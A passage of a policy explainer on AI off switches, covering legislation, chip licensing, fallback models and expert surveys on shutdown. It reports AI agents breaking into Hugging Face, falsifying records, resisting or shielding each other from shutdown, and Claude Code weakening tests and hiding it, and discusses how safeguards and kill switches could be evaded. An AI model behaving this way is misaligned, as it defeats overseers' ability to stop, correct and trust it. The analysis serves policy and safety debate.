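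Competition adds to the cost of stopping, because customers may not come back. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed contracts with the department, so the refusal didn't prevent the military from using AI. Anthropic warned in court filings that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it held to its terms, which is evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue on principle. Those contracts were a small part of what it had to lose, though, since investors valued the company at $380 billion. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's US app chart during the dispute.

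### The dismissal of Sam Altman

An organisation's own staff may also prevent it from stopping. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Two days later, *Why can't you just turn it off?* (Roko, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the dismissal as an attempt to switch off the company's rapid push towards smarter-than-human AI. Roko argued that the board failed because Altman rallied the staff, who threatened to leave, and because people care a lot about money and little about small changes in the risk of catastrophe.

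Roko also anticipated the reply that people would become willing to switch the system off once the danger was obvious. They would still need to be able to, and they may not take the threat seriously until the AI is too powerful to stop.

When the board appointed another interim chief executive, one reader told Roko that the post had been "entirely wrong". Altman was back in charge a few days later, so Roko had been right about who would win. But the dispute may not have been about switching off AI. In the replies to *Why can't you just turn it off?*, one reader pointed out that people who use the phrase mean turning off a machine that appears dangerous, whereas this had been an attempt to turn off a company. The same reader doubted that fear of AI was the most plausible explanation for the dismissal. The board said publicly that it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid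 with it.

Another reader thought the staff might have reacted differently if the board had shown them proof of serious wrongdoing. A third asked why a mass departure would count as a defeat for a board that wanted to stop the work, but conceded that the staff would probably rebuild the project elsewhere.

The critics are right that the episode is almost no evidence about switching off a machine, since nobody tried to stop a model. It is better evidence about halting a research programme. The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but it needed the cooperation of employees who could work elsewhere. Even on that question, the episode is a poor test of how people behave when they face danger, because the board never told the staff that there was any.

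OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a better test of Roko's dilemma, because the company took the danger seriously while the switch still worked. But OpenAI kept selling its existing products during the pauses, and Anthropic still had Opus 4.8 to offer customers when it withdrew Fable 5. Both companies could afford to stop one thing because they had something else to sell, which would not be true of a company told to withdraw all its models.

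## Have governments and engineers built a working off switch?

When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had no law for this, so it used its power over exports. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create one. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, they complained that no rule required developers of the most powerful models to be able to stop those models, and cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement.

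In 2016, Schmidt and Obama mentioned the off switch as a reason not to worry about AI. Ten years later, worried people were demanding an off switch, and some of the officials who turned them down said that AI could not simply be turned off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies were already working on emergency brakes, but that there was no single off switch for AI as a whole.

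### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to require an off switch in 2024 with a bill known as SB 1047. The bill covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of those models. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown."

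A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives (copies and modified versions), if the model and derivatives were "controlled by a developer". The definition did not include deleting the model's weights. The developer had to write down when it would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The words "controlled by a developer" excluded every copy that someone else had downloaded. Developers of open models had objected that they could not stop such copies, so a duty to stop them would in effect forbid publishing weights. Limiting the duty met that objection, but it meant a company could publish a dangerous model, switch off its own servers when asked, and comply fully while thousands of copies ran elsewhere.

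Open-model developers still had reason to dislike the bill, because its other duties did cover those copies. Before publishing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause mass casualties or similar harm, and could not publish if the risk was unreasonable. Such safety is hard to promise when anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes a backlash in Silicon Valley and lists Meta among the companies the bill would affect.

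To reach some models held by other people, the bill required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer using enough of them to train a covered model. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. An eight-chip server performing 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 400 years to reach the 10²⁶ threshold, so the requirement would probably not have applied to a customer running a published model on one such server.

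Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to keep an off switch.

### A stop button in Europe and a promise in Seoul

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or control critical infrastructure, but not chatbots in general. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that the person in charge can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because a machine that loses power mid-movement may be more dangerous than one that keeps going.

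This button stops one system in one organisation. If a bank presses it, the model behind the bank's system can keep running for everyone else. The duty also hasn't taken effect. In July 2026, an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Google and Samsung made a promise that the press called a kill switch. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the promise had no legal force, did not define the thresholds, and did not apply to competitors who had stayed away. The nickname was also misleading, because a company could keep the promise by choosing to hold back a risky model, without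 having any means of stopping one already in use.

The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary too. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it cannot oblige a company to keep an off switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. It applies to companies that offer others a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities.

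The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage would count. So would earlier signs of trouble, such as a system interfering with a shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. A company could appeal within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the system's weights so that investigators could study what went wrong.

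A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that barely meets the $500 million threshold takes in only about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would lose less by paying the fine than by giving up that revenue. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which might worry such a company more than the fine.

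The bill may not cover the incidents that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "structured testing", but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. It could be argued that the attack still counts, because the bill defines one kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. It is also unclear whether the bill covers the Fable 5 case, because none of its definitions plainly includes a model that someone has tricked into giving out restricted information.

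Most people who run downloaded weights would also be exempt, because they don't earn $500 million from them. The department could widen the definitions later, but it would still have to find the operators.

Another bill in Congress, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require developers to install a switch but, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports, would let the companies decide whether to use it. A company reluctant to lose money could therefore leave its system running. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill. This required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His concern about such a broad mandate was fair, but the cost and revenue thresholds in Lieu and Moran's bill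 largely address it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for finding agents, identifying who built them and withdrawing their access. Such guidelines might have helped more than a switch did in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI noticed the attack too late. Bill Gates has similarly argued for compulsory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

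None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Lieu and Moran's bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress took over in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump said before the elections that he would veto their legislation. DW notes that even if the bill passes, the government will depend on private companies to cooperate. Anthropic cooperated within hours in June, although it objected.

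### Britain's missing power

British ministers have no comparable power over data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons in June 2026 that this would surprise most people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an AI emergency. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he meant it only as a last resort.

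The government rejected the proposal, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, but it doesn't answer Sobel's concern about a dangerous system running in a British data centre, where a British order could work. A stronger objection is that shutting down a whole data centre would also stop everything else it hosts. Sobel's text partly allows for that, because a minister could order just the AI system to be shut down.

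In October the government proposed an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It would make incidents easier to notice but would not give ministers an off switch.

### Switches inside chips

In principle, a switch built into AI chips could stop any model running on chips with the switch, including downloaded copies, no matter who was using them or where.

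One proposal from 2024, which Slashdot summarised, would make each chip depend on a digital licence. In outline, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a protected circuit that can check digital signatures.
2. A licensing authority issues a signed file that names the chip and sets an expiry date.
3. The chip checks the file when it starts up and at intervals afterwards.
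4. If the signature is wrong or the date has passed, the chip slows down or stops working.

With this design, nobody has to send the chip a signal to turn it off. An operator who disconnects it from the internet to avoid control also cuts it off from its next licence. It is hard to choose how long a licence should last. A chip with a 30-day licence could keep running for up to 30 days after the authority stopped renewing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only two days. A one-hour licence would stop the chip much sooner, but an hour-long fault at the licensing authority could then stop every chip that relied on it, including those in hospitals.

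The authority could also refuse new licences to a smuggler, or to an operator that ignored a shutdown order, while everyone else's chips kept working. The same 2024 proposal would require several parties to approve very large training runs, much as using some nuclear weapons requires more than one person's permission. Requiring several approvals would make it harder for one government, or one thief with a stolen key, to abuse the switch.

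In 2025, a US lawmaker proposed a narrower set of controls, including location checks and limits on starting up chips, to keep Nvidia's products from being smuggled into China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* as a response to that plan. In the statement, the company argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable the chips. Nvidia's processors are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. The company cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

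Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but its security argument is sound within limits, and strongest against a secret switch in every processor. A public licensing scheme for data-centre chips would not affect scanners and would let outside experts look for flaws. It would still create a very attractive target for attackers, who might include the kind of AI system that the switch was meant to stop. An AI that obtained the signing keys might be able to keep its own chips running and turn off the defenders' chips.

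Even a flawless design would take years to matter, since the Nvidia chips already in use have, according to the company, no kill switch.

### What if a rogue AI had already spread?

Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that one country might, in principle, take quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He wrote the study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, for RAND, an American research organisation.

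The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. In 1962 an American test about 400 km above the Pacific put out some of the streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away, but most of the islands' electricity stayed on. It is hard to predict how many modern data centres such a pulse would disable. Some might keep running on protected equipment while hospitals lost power, and another nuclear state might mistake the explosion for an attack.

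Vermeer also considered shutting down the global internet, which might keep copies of the AI from spreading or working together. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so operators in many countries would have to help. Copies could keep running on the machines they were already on, while the people trying to find them would lose much of their ability to communicate.

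His remaining option was to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. To reach its copies, these programs might have to enter other people's computers and spread about as well as the rogue AI did. A government would then have to trust that it could control the new programs better than someone had controlled the rogue AI.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises the study's finding that none of the three is a reliable solution, and that all are highly uncertain and risk catastrophic collateral damage. They are a poor backup if a company fails to stop a model before copies exist elsewhere.

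A government might also spend the first days working out what was attacking it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. Identifying the attacker was one of their main needs. The delay is realistic enough, since OpenAI took nine days to link its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

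The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Soares and Yudkowsky work, wants governments to be able to act long before that point. In 2025 its researchers called for an international "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. They favoured building the switch first and then using it. MIRI's draft agreement from the same year would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. It would also require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

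This is the most ambitious version of halting training, but it would leave existing open models on people's disks, and an eight-chip server running one could fall below the monitoring limit. That gap matters less to MIRI, whose main concern is AI much more capable than today's, than to someone worried about present-day hacking. The larger obstacle is political. The United States and China would both have to accept inspections and give up the systems they hope to build, before a disaster had convinced either that this was necessary.

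### Falling back to a weaker model

Officials and companies would be more willing to use any of these switches if something else could take over the work. One idea, known as safe fallback, is for an operator to shut down a dangerous model and temporarily move its users to a weaker one that there is more reason to trust. In some cases, ordinary software or human staff could take over instead.

Suppose a company uses a new model to watch its network for attacks, and the model's developer gets credible reports that some instances are helping attackers. The developer redirects the company's requests to an older model, using instructions that staff have already adapted and tested for that model. The company brings in security staff to check the older model's work. After finding and fixing the problem, the developer restores the new model.

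The gateways that serve hosted models make it fairly easy to redirect work to another model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its service pointed users to Opus 4.8 but didn't check whether each customer's software would still work properly. The AI Kill Switch Act lists moving work to "a backup system or an earlier version" among the measures the Department of Homeland Security should consider, so the department could leave it out of the final rules.

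A fallback lowers the cost of stopping a service early. In the earlier example, stopping the service cost $7 billion and was worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeded 0.7%. If a fallback cut that cost to $700 million, the threshold would fall to 0.07%. An official could then act on much weaker evidence, when fewer people had been harmed.

Other critical services already work under similar rules. American hospitals must have emergency generators that can supply critical equipment within about ten seconds, and must test them every month. EU rules require banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. An AI model is harder to back up than the power grid, because a generator supplies the same electricity, while a weaker model may do the job worse without anyone noticing. An older version from the same developer may also share the fault that made the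 new one dangerous. For the most important work, a model from another company or a manual procedure would be safer, though harder to prepare.

Somebody would also have to pay for this preparation. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who heads a security company, says that large firms can afford to invest in several models, while smaller ones tend to depend on the same few models and are more exposed to a shutdown. A rule that made developers provide the fallback would help smaller firms most.

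### What anyone has tested

| Way of stopping AI | Status in late 2026 | Closest thing to a practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a hosted model | The US government used export rules to force it | The Fable 5 suspension |
| Stop button for high-risk systems in the EU | Law, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | Emergency stops on ordinary machines |
| Shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | None |
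| Emergency power over British data centres | Rejected by the government | None |
| Licences that can disable AI chips | Proposal | None on AI chips at large scale |
| International halt to AI development | Draft agreement | None |
| Measures against a rogue AI that has spread | Studies | RAND's exercise, with people but no real AI |
| Safe fallback | Optional measure in a US bill | Customers changing models after a withdrawal |

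Of these tests, only the Fable 5 suspension took a leading model away from the public. The developer complied, and the model did nothing to interfere. Nobody has run a comparable test outside a laboratory on a system that was trying to avoid shutdown.

Regular drills could fill part of that gap. SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to check every year whether a developer was meeting its duties, including the duty to be able to carry out a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for an audit after a government-ordered shutdown but doesn't require a drill beforehand. In a drill, a developer could take a model offline at a quiet hour, move its customers to the fallback, and have outsiders search for anything still running, like the version that OpenAI's staff missed in July.

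## Who still holds the objection, and in what reduced form?

By 2026, legislators in Washington and London were proposing laws because they doubted that AI had a working off switch. Not long before, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts who had studied or worked in machine learning, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

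Field took the statement from interviews in which Vael Gates, another researcher, presented AI experts with the standard arguments about existential risk and asked for their views. Field used Claude to extract the objections from 42 transcripts, then turned the nine leading ones into survey statements. The off-switch objection was common enough among the experts to make the list. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

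| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

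People in industry were more likely than academics to see AI as a tool and to think its risks were overstated, but slightly less likely to think they could always turn it off. That last difference could easily be due to chance, since the industry group had only about 14 people.

The group of safety researchers was smaller still. Its averages are consistent with seven people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. If there were seven, their average of 1.29 means that nobody agreed with the objection, but so few people, mostly from one programme, are a poor guide to the views of safety researchers in general. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded, so the larger groups may be unrepresentative too.

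People who knew more about safety research agreed less often. Of those familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people who are already worried learn the vocabulary. About 25 respondents knew the term, and roughly four of them agreed with the objection. If all seven safety researchers were among the 25, then about four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. That would narrow the gap, which rests on a handful of people. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that left out existential risk. Opinions barely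 changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

The statement's wording also matters. Someone who thinks people can usually turn AIs off should disagree because of the word "always", and "our AIs" leaves out a stranger's copy of an open-weight model. At least 12% of respondents must have agreed with the statement while also saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since 77% expressed the second opinion.

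Field's survey results, published in February 2025, show that the objection was still common among experts nine years after Schmidt and Obama voiced it. They came out before Palisade's shutdown tests and the suspensions and break-ins of 2026. A single survey can't show whether the objection has declined, because that would require asking the same question at two different times.

### What optimists say when nobody prompts them

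*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the arguments people make unprompted, rather than the statements they agree with on a form. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. Language models extracted the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, the guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.

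The researchers sorted the optimistic arguments into 38 lines of reasoning, one of which mentions unplugging. It holds that AI systems stay under human control, so people can oversee them, unplug them or shut them down with kill switches, much as societies already manage powerful people with laws and safeguards. Four guests argued this way, once each, which is about 4% of the 101 entries in the optimistic catalogue, and none of the four relied on unplugging alone.

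Optimists more often argued that there would be no dangerous AI to switch off. Ten guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Eight said the danger comes from people misusing AI, and five said a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave humans.

Podcast guests are an unusual group, and language models grouped their arguments. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the grouping. The counts also combine eight years, so neither they nor Field's survey shows a decline. Still, the two studies are consistent, because many experts can accept the objection when asked about it even if few prominent optimists build their case on it.

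Koçak and colleagues also compared each optimist's argument with each pessimist's to find where they first disagreed. About 40% of these disagreements were over causes, 26% over forecasts, and only 19% over present facts. This helps explain why a real shutdown such as the Fable 5 suspension, which settles only a present fact, changes few minds.

### Tyson and Schmidt at the museum

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs New York's Hayden Planetarium, has changed his views on AI considerably. In the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), the transcript of a public debate on AI that he chaired, Tyson said his deepest doubt concerned consciousness. Nobody understands it in people, so he saw no reason to assume that a clever enough computer would acquire it. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist, replied that a machine able to do every job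 as well as a person would pose the same problem whether or not it was conscious.

During audience questions, someone asked whether it would be murder to pull the plug on an intelligent machine that was trying to kill you. The physicist Max Tegmark answered that police may already stop a human attacker, and neither of them questioned whether pulling the plug would work.

InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that Tyson later told a technology conference that AI needed some checks and balances, but dismissed the idea of AI overlords dominating the world. By 17 March 2026 he took that danger seriously. According to the transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), he closed another debate at the museum by saying that most AI, including its use in medicine, should continue, but that superintelligence was "lethal" and "no one should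 build it". He wanted every country to agree to this by treaty, and compared the situation to the Cold War, when the prospect of mutual destruction brought the superpowers to negotiate.

Tyson earlier doubted that the danger was real, so his case is better evidence that scepticism in general has weakened than that people have stopped believing AI could be switched off. But a treaty against building something makes most sense if you don't expect to be able to stop it once it's built.

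Schmidt sat on the same panel. In 2016 he had expected people to notice a dangerous AI and turn off the computers. Now he said that superintelligence, if it ever arrived, "can be contained and it can be driven", and that other AI systems would control it. If AI did not follow human values, he said, "we should stop and regulate it". He did mention an off switch when describing the personal assistant he expects everyone to have by 2030, saying "you can turn it off if you don't like it".

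Schmidt's remarks contain parts of several narrower claims that critics of AI-risk arguments can still defend. Each claim needs to be considered separately, because a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Operators can stop today's hosted models

The company running a hosted model can stop it for everyone, while a user who turns off their own assistant stops it only for themselves. The Fable 5 suspension showed that a company can do this in an evening. The four podcast guests who mentioned unplugging had a good case if they meant hosted models.

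Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies will use this power in time, because companies have explained away earlier warnings. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they argue that if companies keep doing this, they will learn nothing from these incidents, and the only protection left will be that models aren't yet good enough to escape. The next unexpected jump in ability would remove that protection.

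The problem with this argument is that explaining a model's behavior doesn't always excuse it. Google DeepMind's researchers attributed Gemini's shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions, then tested that explanation by writing clearer instructions. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff attributed suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the work continue.

Both explanations sounded reasonable, but as far as OpenAI's timeline shows, its staff relied on theirs without testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have evidence that companies sometimes rely on untested explanations. They have less evidence that companies always do, since OpenAI later paused much of its own research in response to warnings.

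They forecast that a smarter-than-human system would hide its plans, escape unnoticed, and know its own weaknesses and ours better than we do. The July attack supports the prediction that people would notice late. It gives little support to the prediction of concealment, since the agents showed little interest in deceiving people.

Defenders can accept all this by keeping the claim limited to today's models. But the claim then doesn't cover next year's models, and most people who worry about AI are worried about those.

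### AI depends on electricity, chips and repairs

Current AI can't maintain itself. At the 2026 debate, Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California described AI as an "enormous material infrastructure" of mines, data centres and workers who label data. She put the large technology companies' 2026 spending on it at $700 billion, about 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Crawford was arguing about AI's social and environmental harms, but her description also shows that AI needs many people to keep it running.

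One of Fridman's guests, unnamed in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue, used this dependence to argue that AI wouldn't cause human extinction. According to their summary of the argument, present and near-future AI can't survive or reproduce without human infrastructure, and superintelligence will probably arrive before that changes. If such a system brought down civilisation, it would die out too, and some people would survive.

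This argument offers little reassurance. It rules out human extinction but still allows everything else to collapse. If it is also meant to show that an AI would leave its human suppliers alone, it must assume that the AI plans for its own future, which is the same assumption that leads theorists to expect shutdown resistance. A system working on a short task might do great damage without taking into account who would replace its chips.

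An AI's dependence on people also gives them much less control than it seems to, because some supplies take far longer than others to have an effect when cut off. A data centre without electricity stops once its batteries and generators run out, but one without repairs declines slowly. At an invented failure rate of a tenth of the remaining chips each year, half would still work after six and a half years with no replacements. Refusing to sell new chips would take even longer to stop anything. In an emergency lasting days, only cutting the electricity could act fast enough, and the people who control it would have to agree to do so.

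Soares would add that an AI's dependence on humans is temporary. He told the museum audience that humans are dangerous because a group of them dropped naked on the savanna would eventually build nuclear weapons, whereas many people picture the danger from AI as somebody handing it weapons. An AI that could invent its own technology, as humans did, could presumably also learn to run its own power stations and factories.

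This is a forecast too, and the comparison leaves out a difficulty. Humans took many thousands of years to get from the savanna to nuclear weapons, and in that time they didn't depend on a stronger species that could cut off their food. Soares expects AI to be much faster because computers run faster than brains. That would speed up the thinking, but building a chip factory also involves moving earth, pouring concrete and waiting for deliveries. How much time people would have depends on how quickly an AI could get physical work done, possibly by paying people to do it, and nobody has good evidence about that.

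### Nobody has shown that shutdown would fail in a catastrophe

Thorstad treats "we could shut it down" as a natural objection to the case for existential risk. Defenders of that case reply that shutdown would be difficult, and he asks whether their existing arguments prove this.

He sets them a fairly exact task. They must show that it is hard to build an agent that does three things:

- It shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.
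- It doesn't try to prevent such a request.
- It is otherwise good at pursuing its goals.

Thorstad's standard allows much behaviour that other researchers count as failure. An agent that ignores a stop request during a maths quiz could still meet it. Unlike Thornley, he also doesn't mind if an agent encourages people to shut it down, because that would be welcome in an agent that was about to cause a disaster.

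Thorstad finds that the theorems and experiments each need substantial extra assumptions or evidence to show what he asks for, though he does not conclude that shutdown would work. He concludes that researchers should defend those assumptions, and that if the assumptions are false, the case for spending money and political effort on existential risk is weaker.

The best answer to Thorstad is that the burden of proof should fall on developers to show that shutdown works, as it does on engineers who design a nuclear reactor, and not on critics to show that it would fail. Thorstad can reply that he is assessing an argument for existential risk, and high stakes don't fix a gap in an argument. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. A philosopher deciding what to believe should take into account that nobody has proved the danger, but a company deciding whether to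 release a powerful agent should consider that nobody has proved it safe either.

Thorstad's task also begins with a request to shut down. In this reference's terms, it covers compliance but not noticing, reach or willingness. While agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, nobody at OpenAI asked them to stop, because nobody there knew they were inside. An agent could satisfy all three of Thorstad's conditions and still cause a catastrophe if nobody asked it to shut down. This reply rests on evidence that people were slow to notice real incidents, though none came close to an existential catastrophe.

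In the museum debate, Soares and Schmidt also argued briefly about whether AI systems follow instructions. Soares said that when asked to write software that passes certain tests, Claude Code sometimes makes the tests easier instead. When the user objects, he said, it agrees that this was wrong, then does it again and may hide the change better. Schmidt said the remedy was to tell the system to carry out all the steps, and that it would then obey. Soares replied, "Sometimes," but Schmidt insisted, "It will, trust me."

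The experiments on shutdown requests favour Schmidt more than one might expect, since the best models of 2026 almost always stopped when they could verify that the request was real. Soares's example is about honest work, which is harder to check than shutdown because a model can appear to comply, whereas a program either ends or carries on. An agent that reliably obeys the stop command may therefore still do things that would make its operator want to stop it, if the operator knew about them.

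### Many safeguards instead of one switch

Other critics of AI-risk arguments have stopped relying on the switch as the main defence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to learn from accidents. They also argue that safety doesn't have to come from the model's own goals. The off switch becomes one safeguard among many, because organisations can also monitor a system, limit what it can access, audit its work, and install circuit breakers that act whether or not the system cooperates.

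According to Field, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts it at 99%. Koçak and colleagues use the two men as their main example of a disagreement about existential risk.

According to a software-generated summary of his interview, LeCun expects capable AI to emerge gradually, with people improving the safeguards as they go. He argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and he sees this as a continuing contest with no single decisive moment. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so no company or country gains a lasting advantage.

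LeCun's version of safety doesn't need an off switch, and it makes one harder to use because the quick spread that stops any one group from dominating also puts capable models in the hands of people whom nobody can order to stop. He is betting that many defenders with good AI will beat a few attackers with good AI. Relying on an off switch means counting on a model having few owners, so it is hard to hold both positions about the same model.

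Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says control would require something like the most complex software ever written, running without bugs for a hundred years or more. He adds that people can recover from an ordinary computer security failure but would get no second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

He sets the standard too high, since nobody guarantees that aeroplanes will never crash. But a milder form of his point about time still holds. If the safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously in any year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be about 10%. At 1% a year, it would be about 63%. LeCun would answer that the yearly risk should fall as people learn, as it has with flying. That answer works only if people survive the early failures and can study them.

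Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether people could recover from the worst failures. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. People have recovered from every AI incident so far, which fits LeCun's view, but this would also be true if Yampolskiy were right, until the first failure that nobody could repair. Both are forecasting, and more years of minor incidents would do little to show who is right.

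Researchers have better evidence on whether several safeguards are as strong as they look on paper. Suppose a company has four, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss the same act only once in 10,000 times. But suppose that one dangerous act in a hundred comes from a system that has found a way around all of them. The overall failure rate is then about one in a hundred, a hundred times worse than the company thinks. (These numbers are invented.)

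The incidents of 2026 show several ways safeguards can fail together. OpenAI's agents shared a message board, so a weakness that one found became available to the rest. Some agents also falsified records that investigators would need. Schmidt's proposal that AI should control AI has a similar problem, since models sometimes protect each other from shutdown. Additional safeguards can still be useful, but an operator should choose ones that fail for different reasons, such as a power switch that no software can reach.

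People also remove safeguards themselves. At the museum, Soares recalled that people used to tell him no one would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, or to train AI to act autonomously. (The transcript attributes these lines to Schmidt, but they are evidently Soares's.) Companies now routinely do both. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that companies did this because today's systems are useful and mostly harmless, and that they might be more careful with dangerous ones. But OpenAI disabled some safeguards for tests meant to show how dangerous its models were.

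### Could an AI talk people out of stopping it?

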